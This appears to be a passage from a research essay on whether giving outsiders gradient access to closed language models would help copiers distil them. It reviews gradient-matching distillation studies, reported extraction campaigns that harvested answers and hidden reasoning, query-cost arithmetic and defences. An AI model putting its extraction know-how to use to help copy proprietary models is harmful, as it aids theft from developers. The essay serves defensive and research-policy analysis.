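where $J_z$ and $J_h$ are the Jacobians of the logits and the hidden state. Every row of $J_z$ is a weighted sum of the rows of $J_h$. If the hidden state has two numbers and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then the third logit's gradient is always the sum of the other two.

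The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent. The rank of $J_z$ can't exceed the hidden width, which is 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B. So for a long text, 3,072 well-chosen gradients determine all 128,256, a reduction by a factor of about 42. The same limit applies to the log-probabilities, because their gradients are also weighted sums of the rows of $J_h$.

To fill in the missing rows, a copier needs to know how the logits depend on one another, but it doesn't need $W$. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) proves that a model's logits all lie in a space with no more dimensions than the hidden width. A copier can find that space by collecting enough logit vectors from different prompts, and the columns of $J_z$ lie in it too. According to *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), earlier attacks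 had already used this structure to steal information about models from their outputs.

The rank limit also applies to the student. A student with a hidden size of 1,024 has a logit Jacobian of rank at most 1,024, so it can't fully match one of rank 3,072. Its outputs are similarly limited, as *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) described for language models in general.

Golden reports far lower ranks, with a few directions accounting for most of the prediction. But that result is for a "detached" Jacobian, which treats parts of the normalisation, activation and attention steps as constants. Multiplying it by the input embeddings reproduces the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million. This doesn't hold for the ordinary Jacobian, which describes how the output changes with the input. Golden's finding therefore doesn't show that a copier could copy a model using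 only a few gradients.

### Gradient Knowledge Distillation

The most direct test on a language model used BERT, an older model that reads a whole passage at once and can classify it after extra training. In *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Li and Sun (2022) distilled a 12-layer BERT into 6-layer students. They copied the teacher's embedding table into each student and froze it.

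Wang and colleagues' loss takes the gradient of the largest class probability with respect to each token's embedding vector, scales each gradient to length one, and adds up the squared differences between teacher and student. Probability gradients shrink when the teacher is confident, and the scaling cancels this effect. A weakness is that each network uses its own most probable class. When the student and teacher disagree on a task with two classes, the loss compares the gradient of one class's probability with the gradient of the other's.

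They also had to switch off dropout, a common training method that sets random numbers in the network to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. Dropout keeps the average input the same but changes the average slope of a curved function. With 10% dropout, the average slope of $x^2$ at $x=1$ is 2.22 instead of 2. In one of their BERT students, the average input gradient with dropout had a cosine similarity of only 0.84 with the gradient without it.

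The table shows the average score on four language tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The last two columns measure fidelity on the film reviews. Word importance is a score computed from gradients, and the table gives its correlation with the teacher's scores, multiplied by 100.

| Student | Average task score | Agreement with teacher's labels | Agreement on word importance |
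|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 83.1 | 93.7 | 31.2 |
| Hidden states added | 83.2 | 93.7 | 31.6 |
| Input gradients added | 83.5 | 94.3 | 49.7 |
| Input gradients and hidden-state terms added | 83.7 | 94.9 | 53.5 |

The teacher scored 85.0, so matching input gradients closed about a fifth of the gap left by ordinary distillation, and the fullest version closed about a third. The hidden-state terms in that version match the vectors that BERT uses to summarise a passage and the gradients with respect to those vectors. An outsider with only input gradients couldn't use these terms.

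Even the gain of 0.4 points may not all come from matching gradients. The fullest version scored 83.7 without dropout and 83.2 with it, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that dropout disrupts the gradient match. They don't report ordinary distillation without dropout, so turning dropout off might have raised the score by itself. They also don't report how much scores varied between runs. Training took about twice as long as ordinary distillation, at 7.5 hours against 3.7 on the largest dataset.

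#### Copying behaviour and copying skill

Input gradients improved the student's fidelity to the teacher more than its accuracy. On the film reviews, the students trained with and without them were both 92.0% accurate, but the one trained with them agreed with the teacher slightly more. On the sentence-pair task, accuracy rose by 0.7 points and agreement with the teacher's labels by 1.6 points. Agreement on word importance more than doubled on that task, from 15.8 to 35.6, so the student had learned to respond to words more as the teacher does.

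The improvement in word importance is less impressive than it looks, because the scores come from the same gradients that the loss trains. It still wasn't guaranteed, since the loss scales every token's gradient to the same length and so doesn't directly teach the student which tokens have the largest gradients. With a correlation of about 0.5, the student is still far from a copy of the teacher.

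Wang and colleagues didn't vary the number of training examples, so we can't tell how much more data the ordinary student would have needed to catch up. Their students also started with the teacher's embeddings and first six layers. An outsider has neither, and a student that starts with half of its teacher's layers may need much less help from gradients, or may match them much more easily.

Wang and colleagues also tested a student whose embeddings didn't match the teacher's. This was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT already distilled during pretraining. Because of the mismatch, they dropped the input gradients and matched only the gradients at the hidden passage summaries. The average score was 84.3, compared with 83.6 for ordinary distillation and 84.1 for distillation with hidden states. Matching gradients thus added about 0.2 points over distillation with hidden states, and it required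 access to the teacher's hidden layers.

### One importance score per token

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AD-KD*, avoided the problem of coordinates by reducing each token's gradient to a single number. They used integrated gradients, with a baseline in which padding tokens replace the text. This method multiplies each embedding number's distance from the baseline by the output's derivative with respect to that number, averaged over steps between the baseline and the real text. Their main tests used a single step, so the average was just the derivative at the real text. Each token's score was the length of the resulting vector.

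In the earlier example, with a baseline of zero, "good" scores 2 in both models despite their different gradients. Teacher and student can therefore have unrelated embedding tables, though they still need the same tokens. However, this kind of score keeps no direction or sign, so it shows that a word matters but not which way it changes the answer.

Wu and colleagues also used a 12-layer BERT teacher and 6-layer students, and matched the scores for every possible class. On the test sets of eight language tasks, their students averaged 79.6, compared with 78.6 for ordinary distillation and 81.4 for the teacher. More than half of the total gain came from judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score rose from 42.3 to 47.0. On film reviews, the score fell from 92.0 to 91.8. Wu and colleagues suspect that the sentences in that dataset are so short that the student already learns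 which words matter from the teacher's outputs.

They found that importance scores at the input worked better than scores at intermediate layers, which is convenient for an outsider. But they didn't vary the amount of training data either. The gain was 0.7 points on a task with about 7,000 examples and also on one with about 108,000. If gradients mainly made up for a lack of data, we would expect a larger gain on the smaller task, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be strong evidence.

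### Work on generative models

BERT classifies text rather than generating it, and no published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a generative language model to match a teacher's input gradients or Jacobian. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues traced derivative matching to papers by Czarnecki and colleagues (2017) and Srinivas and Fleuret (2018).

Several methods are easily confused with gradient matching. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the teacher's gradients pick out the most influential tokens in a text, and the student learns to write those tokens along with its answer. The gradients only select the training data. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) inserts a teacher's word-importance maps directly into a translation student's attention. Maps from the teacher's attention helped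 more, and more consistently, than most gradient-based ones. Because the student receives maps computed from the finished translation even during testing, the experiment measures how informative a map is, not how well a student can learn from it.

Researchers also interpret language models by computing Jacobians inside them. The Jacobian lens, which *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses, averages the derivatives of final hidden states with respect to an intermediate hidden state, and uses the average to identify which tokens the intermediate state is leading towards. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) applies the lens to distilled students to see at which depth they resemble their teachers, but doesn't use the Jacobians as training targets.

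#### Score matching

The word "score" causes more trouble. In statistics, the score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-density with respect to the variable, and score matching fits a model by comparing such gradients. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, point out that this definition doesn't apply to tokens, because it needs a continuous variable. They replace the derivative with a comparison between tokens. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, their loss contains

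$$\big[(S_a-S_b)-(T_a-T_b)\big]^2$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the student's and teacher's logits at the same position. If the teacher's logits for two tokens are 4 and 1, the student has to put the first one 3 above the second, but is free to use 10 and 7. The loss adds up these terms, with weights, over all pairs of tokens in a vocabulary that the models share.

Logit matching compares the teacher's and student's outputs for the same input, so a copier needs the teacher's logits but not its gradients. The comparison gives the student no information about how the teacher's output would change if the input changed.

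Some experimental language models do work with continuous inputs, generating text by gradually removing noise from vectors. *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists methods for such models that compare true scores, which are slopes of a probability density over noisy text, taken with respect to the noisy vectors. A gradient query to an ordinary language model would instead return slopes of next-token logits.

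#### Learning from perturbed inputs

Cai and colleagues came closest to testing Jacobian matching in generative models. They trained students from scratch on a teacher's predictions for distorted text. In one version, they added small random amounts of eight other tokens' embeddings at every position and gave the teacher and student the same distorted input. For small noise, this is the method that Srinivas and Fleuret proposed as equivalent to matching Jacobians.

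Adding noise lowered the loss on ordinary text by a further 0.015 nats on average for a student with 135 million parameters, and by 0.012 for one with half a billion. Blending each pair of neighbouring tokens into one position worked better, with reductions of 0.025 and 0.020 nats. A reduction of 0.02 nats means that the model gives the correct next token about 2% more probability. These gains are small, but ordinary distillation itself lowered the smaller student's loss by only 0.017 nats compared with training without a teacher.

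However, the students did not learn the teacher's slopes. Cai and colleagues moved the input a small step along the noise direction and recorded how each model's next-token probabilities changed. For every student they trained, with or without noise, the correlation between its changes and the teacher's was at most about 0.03, where a perfect copy would score 1.

Another test by Cai and colleagues also suggests that matching slopes did not produce the improvement. When the teacher and student received independent noise, the gain was 0.017 nats, about the same as with shared noise. Noise can match slopes only if both networks receive the same noise, so independent noise should have removed the gain if slope matching had caused it. With a squared-error loss and small independent noise, the slope term becomes $\sigma^2\|\nabla T\|^2+\sigma^2\|\nabla S\|^2$, which only pushes the student's slopes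 towards zero. Cai and colleagues think it more likely that noisy targets keep the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions.

In another experiment, the smaller student trained on 262 million different tokens, repeated 16 times, instead of 4.2 billion tokens seen once. In the best-tuned runs, repetition raised the loss of ordinary distillation by about 0.037 nats, and adding noise to the embeddings removed 0.020 to 0.023 nats of that increase. A copier with little text could get this benefit without gradient access if the teacher's interface accepted noisy embeddings.

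The near-zero correlation means that output matching leaves almost all of the teacher's local response uncopied, so an explicit Jacobian loss would have plenty to correct. But this test measures slopes along random mixtures of unrelated tokens, and a student may be able to ignore those slopes without writing worse text. Training the same students with an added Jacobian loss, and varying the number of training tokens, would show whether matching the slopes improves the text.

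## What would gradient access to a closed frontier model add for someone copying it?

Nobody has published a test of Jacobian matching on a frontier model, so we can only estimate how much gradients would help someone copy one. Copiers already achieve a lot without gradients, and any benefit from gradients would add to that.

### Copying from text

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They had made over 16 million exchanges by February 2026. The counts in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger:

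| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The counts and attributions are Anthropic's own. The counts also overstate the number of training examples, because Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

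In all these campaigns, the companies collected text. They wanted the models' answers and, even more, the reasoning models write before answering, which developers now hide or summarise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attempt that began by July 2026. The operators obtained hidden reasoning by manipulating the model through its normal interface, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

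Other reports give a rougher idea of scale. According to Lawfare, Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models. In September 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies jointly warned that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. That suggests roughly a thousand tokens per interaction.

The largest campaigns may well have collected more than they needed. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, though it doesn't give a number.

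Copying from text has since become harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. To make up for that, a copier would have to learn roughly 10 to 100 times as much from each query.

### Who can get gradients

Customers of closed models normally receive text and, from some models, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Returning gradients would require a different kind of service, because systems built to generate text run only forward passes and discard most of the intermediate results. No closed frontier developer is widely known to have returned input gradients to outsiders. Private agreements with auditors or government institutes might allow it, but their terms are rarely public.

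Safety testers have the best case for gradient access, because gradients let them estimate which changes to a prompt are most likely to trigger a harmful answer instead of trying changes blindly. Charnock and colleagues propose interfaces for testers that would keep the weights on the developer's servers, but any gradients that leave those servers could still help someone train a copy.

### The size of one gradient

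Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the model represents each token with 8,192 numbers. The gradient of a single output then contains about 8.2 million numbers, or 131 million bits at 16 bits each. A token sampled from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000\approx 17$ bits. By this count, one gradient holds as many bits as about 7.7 million sampled tokens.

The same arithmetic implies, absurdly, that a student would learn as much from about 20,000 gradients as from all 151 million replies in Alibaba's campaign. If each reply had 1,000 tokens, the replies would carry at most 2.6 trillion bits altogether, about as many as 20,000 gradients.

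Both figures are upper limits. A student that already gives the next token a probability of one half gains only 1 bit from seeing it. The gradient figure probably overstates the useful information by much more, partly because the numbers contain overlapping information. In the single-index teachers discussed earlier, every gradient is a multiple of the same vector, so each gradient after the first adds only one new number. A language model is far more complicated, but its gradients at similar prompts may still be similar.

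Gradients can also be misleading. The gradient at one point may differ greatly from the gradient a short distance away, and a student that fits it closely then learns something that holds only at that point. Low-precision arithmetic adds rounding errors. Many large models also send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, and the gradient doesn't show which small changes would make the model choose different ones.

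The teacher's gradients are expressed in the coordinates of its own embeddings, so a copier who lacks the teacher's embedding table needs a translation between the two models' embeddings. For a student with 4,096 numbers per token, a translation matrix has 33.6 million unknown entries. A handful of gradients contains that many numbers, so the copier could try to learn the matrix along with the student, but a poor translation would turn correct gradients into wrong targets. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point, that matching hidden representations works only if they carry information that transfers to another model, as opposed to quirks of the teacher.

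Finally, a small student may be unable to fit the slopes without losing some accuracy on the text.

Matching a teacher's logits can add little to a student's training, even though logits provide many more numbers to learn from. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained students on 7,473 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Some students learned from the solutions alone, and others also matched the teacher's logits at every token. The logits add more than 128,000 numbers to the single token that the solution provides at each position.

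Three Qwen students gained between 1.5 and 5.7 percentage points from the logits, depending on the student and the loss. Two Llama students' scores changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points, which could easily be chance on a test of 1,319 questions. A copier without worked solutions would train on the teacher's own text, so logits might help them more or less than they helped these students. But the number of values received clearly did not predict the benefit well.

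### When gradient queries pay off

It is more useful to calculate the copier's gain from measured savings. Let $r$ be the number of value queries that one gradient query replaces, and let $c$ be the cost of a gradient query relative to a value query. The gain is $r/c$, so gradients are worth buying only when $r/c$ is above 1.

The table uses savings from the image experiments described earlier. The CIFAR-100 rows come from the student networks that Srinivas and Fleuret trained without labels, and the last row comes from Milli and colleagues.

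| Experiment | $r$ | Gain if $c=1$ | Gain if $c=2$ | Gain if $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 500 images per class | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 to 10 images per class | about 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 and ResNet-18 | about 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The value of $c$ depends on what limits the copier. If the developer bans each account after a certain number of queries, regardless of what the queries return, $c=1$. If the copier pays for the teacher's arithmetic, $c$ is about 2. The price could be much higher because a backward pass also takes memory. A 1,000-token prompt needs up to 21 gigabytes, at the 21 megabytes per token estimated earlier for a 64-layer model.

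If the developer limits the amount of data it sends, $c$ is about 4,000, because a 1,000-token reply takes up about 4 kilobytes as text, compared with 16 megabytes for a gradient. The savings measured on trained image classifiers are all far too small to make up for that.

Training on slopes also takes the copier roughly twice as much arithmetic per example as ordinary training. When training the student is the copier's main expense, $r$ therefore has to exceed about 2 even if gradient queries cost nothing extra.

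We can also use $r$ to judge how much a limited research programme would help someone copy the model. At $r=10$, replacing Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take about 15 million gradient queries, and the developer would have to send about 250 terabytes. A researcher allowed 10,000 gradient queries would get the equivalent of 100,000 text queries, less than 0.1% of Alibaba's total.

All these values of $r$ come from image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. Outsiders can't measure $r$ on a closed frontier model because they don't have its gradients. Its developer could, but has little reason to publish a result that might help competitors.

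Extrapolating from existing results doesn't help much, because they give conflicting estimates of $r$ for a frontier model. In Milli and colleagues' tests, $r$ fell from about 1,000 to 10 as the teachers became more complex, which suggests a small value for a frontier model. In the theory of exact recovery, $r$ can grow with the size of the input, up to about 8.2 million for the prompt above. But that limit applies to a copier who can choose any input and solve for the weights, which nobody can do for a network anywhere near the size of a frontier model.

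### Reasons to expect a large effect

Gradients have helped most when inputs were scarce. Text is plentiful, but good prompts for a particular skill can be scarce. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations to Claude. It also says that Zhipu built hacking exercises from public collections of software vulnerabilities before collecting another model's solutions. The companies probably wouldn't have gone to this trouble if useful prompts were easy to find. Long software tasks are even harder to produce, because each one needs a working environment where the model can run code.

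Anti-distillation defences also limit queries, which could leave copiers with few enough for gradients to help. But even a hundredfold cut may not be enough. It would leave 1.5 million exchanges of Alibaba's reported total, while the benefit on CIFAR-100 was gone by 10,000 images, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

Gradients might also matter more for skills with short outputs. A model that grades an answer from 1 to 10 returns at most 3.3 bits, however long the answer is. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude for this kind of grading, to produce rewards for training its own model. The gradient of a grade would contain much more information than the grade alone, because it would show how each part of the answer affected the grade. But matching input gradients raised the average score of Wang and colleagues' BERT classifiers, which also have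 short outputs, by only 0.4 points.

The best results with images came from students that had the same architecture as their teachers. Someone copying Claude or GPT knows neither the architecture nor the embeddings. However, some companies sell closed models made by fine-tuning an open-weight model. A copier who identifies the original can start with the same architecture and tokenizer, and almost the same embedding table. The teacher's gradients are then in nearly the same coordinates as the student's, and the student only has to learn what the fine-tuning changed. A large saving is most plausible in this case, but it would expose only the company's fine-tuning, since anyone can already download the original model.

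Amin and colleagues' force fields are the best evidence that a teacher's derivatives can help a student with a different architecture and tens of thousands of training examples. But atomic positions mean the same thing in every model, while embedding coordinates do not.

### Reasons to expect a small effect

Gradient access may add little for copying general abilities, because copiers can get plenty of text, and image models trained on plenty of data did worse when they also had to match the teacher's gradients. Copiers may not need specialised prompts even for narrow skills. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. If general reasoning carries over this well, a shortage of specialised prompts is less of an obstacle, and the extra information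 that gradients provide about each prompt is less useful.

Gradients also fit poorly with the way that current models reason. Suppose the model receives a prompt $x$, writes out some hidden reasoning $z$, and then gives an answer $y$. The probability of the answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Its slope with respect to the prompt has two parts:

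$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\mid x,y}\big[\nabla_x\log p(z\mid x)+\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]$$

The average is over reasoning that leads to the answer $y$. The first part is the prompt's effect on the reasoning, and the second is its direct effect on the answer with the reasoning held fixed. An ordinary backward pass from the answer gives only the second part, because it can't pass through the random choice of tokens.

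When a model's written reasoning is held fixed, the gradient of its answer with respect to the prompt may be close to zero. For example, if the prompt asks for 17 × 24, the model can work out 408 in its reasoning and then copy the number into its answer. A small change to the question then hardly affects the answer, so the gradient contains almost no information about how the model multiplies. The written reasoning would show the steps directly, which helps explain why the companies in Anthropic's report put so much effort into getting it.

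A developer could include the first part by also differentiating the probability of the reasoning and averaging over many samples to reduce the randomness. This would multiply the compute needed for each query. The developer could also return gradients with respect to the hidden reasoning tokens, but these would reveal information about the text the developer wants to hide, including its length.

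The third difficulty is that a gradient describes how a model's output responds to tiny changes in a prompt, while a useful copy has to handle entirely different prompts. Cai and colleagues' student models improved slightly without learning the teacher's gradients, but none were trained directly on those gradients, so doing that could still produce a larger gain.

 These objections apply to general abilities, which the reported campaigns were after, much more than to a narrow skill with short outputs.

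### Forms of gradient access

A developer that wants to help outside researchers can return less than the full gradient. The table compares five options for the same 1,000-token prompt. The last row assumes a model with a trillion weights.

| What the developer returns | Numbers returned | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Full input gradient of one output | 8.2 million | Searching for prompts that trigger a behaviour |
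| Ten directional derivatives | 10 | Measuring sensitivity to chosen changes |
| One importance score per token | 1,000 | Checking which words affected a decision |
| Full gradients for 1,000 fixed prompts | 8.2 billion in total | Comparing analysis methods on shared data |
| Gradient with respect to the weights | 1 trillion | Tracing the influence of training data |

Directional derivatives reveal far fewer numbers than the full gradient, but they may keep much of its value for copying. Recovering the full gradient from sets of ten directional derivatives would take about 819,000 queries, but a copier doesn't need the full gradient. One random direction per state was enough for two of Pfrommer and colleagues' simulated robots, though a prompt has vastly more input numbers than any of their robots.

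Importance scores can also help someone copy a model, though they are of little use in a search for harmful prompts because they don't show in which direction to change the input. Wu and colleagues' BERT students gained about one point from them, and using them doesn't require the teacher's embedding table. Some copiers without that table could therefore find 1,000 scores more useful than 8.2 million derivatives in unfamiliar coordinates.

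Fixed prompts give the developer the most control. It can leave out sensitive subjects, and a copier gains nothing from fraudulent accounts because everyone receives the same file. The copier also can't run the exact recovery algorithms, which require choosing new queries based on earlier answers. But researchers can't follow up on failures they discover themselves.

Weight gradients reveal the most about the model's internals. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, the gradient of the loss for a single token is

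$$\nabla_W\ell=\delta h^\top$$

where $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Every nonzero row is a multiple of $h$, so the gradient exposes the hidden state up to scale. The list of matrices and their sizes also gives away much of the architecture. Researchers who only want to fine-tune the model don't need to see any of this, because the developer can compute the gradients and update the weights on its own servers.

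Smoothing the gradients is unlikely to protect the model, since Milli and colleagues found that smoothed gradients were as useful for copying as raw ones. Deliberate distortion might work better. Fang, Zhang and colleagues trained a transformation of a teacher's logits to mislead students while keeping the teacher's answers accurate. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the teacher's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 50.4%, while a 3-billion-parameter student's fell from 50.8% to 44.0%, below the 49.4% it reached without any logits. A developer could try the same with gradients, but safety testers would then be studying distorted gradients too.

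A better compromise for prompt searches is for the developer to run the gradient-based search on its servers. The tester submits a goal and receives only the prompts the search finds and the model's replies. This keeps most of the value for safety testing and gives a copier little more than ordinary text access. It works best for established methods, because researchers developing a new method often need to inspect the gradients themselves.

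### An experiment to measure the effect

Researchers could measure $r$ for language models without access to a closed one. They would treat open-weight teachers of several sizes, such as 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, as if they were closed. Students would train with or without the teacher's gradients on between 1,000 and 1 million replies, including written reasoning. Plotting each student's score against the number of replies would show $r$, which is how many more replies a student without gradients needs to match the score of one with them.

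At each size, the experiment should compare students trained on text alone, on text and logits, and on text, logits and input gradients. One group of students should share the teacher's embeddings and architecture, and another should share neither, as an outsider's student would. Every method needs the same amount of tuning, especially of the weight on the gradient-matching loss.

Two controls would show where any gain comes from. In the first, the student would match gradients from a different prompt. If this helped as much as matching the correct gradients, the slope loss would only be regularizing the student. In the second, the student would train on more text, using the extra computation that gradient matching would have taken.

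The tests should cover mathematics, coding and long multi-step tasks, and should measure both accuracy and fidelity. They also need many questions. If doubling the number of replies raises accuracy by two points, a saving of $r=1.5$ would appear as a difference of only 1.2 points. With 1,319 questions and accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 1.8 points. Reducing it to 0.4 would take about 26,000 questions, or fewer if the analysis compares the students question by question.

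The computation required is modest. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter student, and a million replies of 1,000 tokens each, one pass through the data takes about $5\times10^{19}$ operations, including the gradients and double backpropagation. A processor that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in about 35 hours. The 70-billion-parameter teacher and the repeated runs would take considerably more computation, but still very little compared with training a frontier model.

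The most informative result would be how $r$ changes with the size of the teacher and the number of replies. If $r$ fell to 1 or below well before a million replies, even for students that share the teacher's embeddings, gradients would add little to the kind of copying that Anthropic and OpenAI describe. If $r$ stayed near 10 for large teachers and unrelated students, a developer would have good reason to count each gradient query as ten text queries when setting limits.
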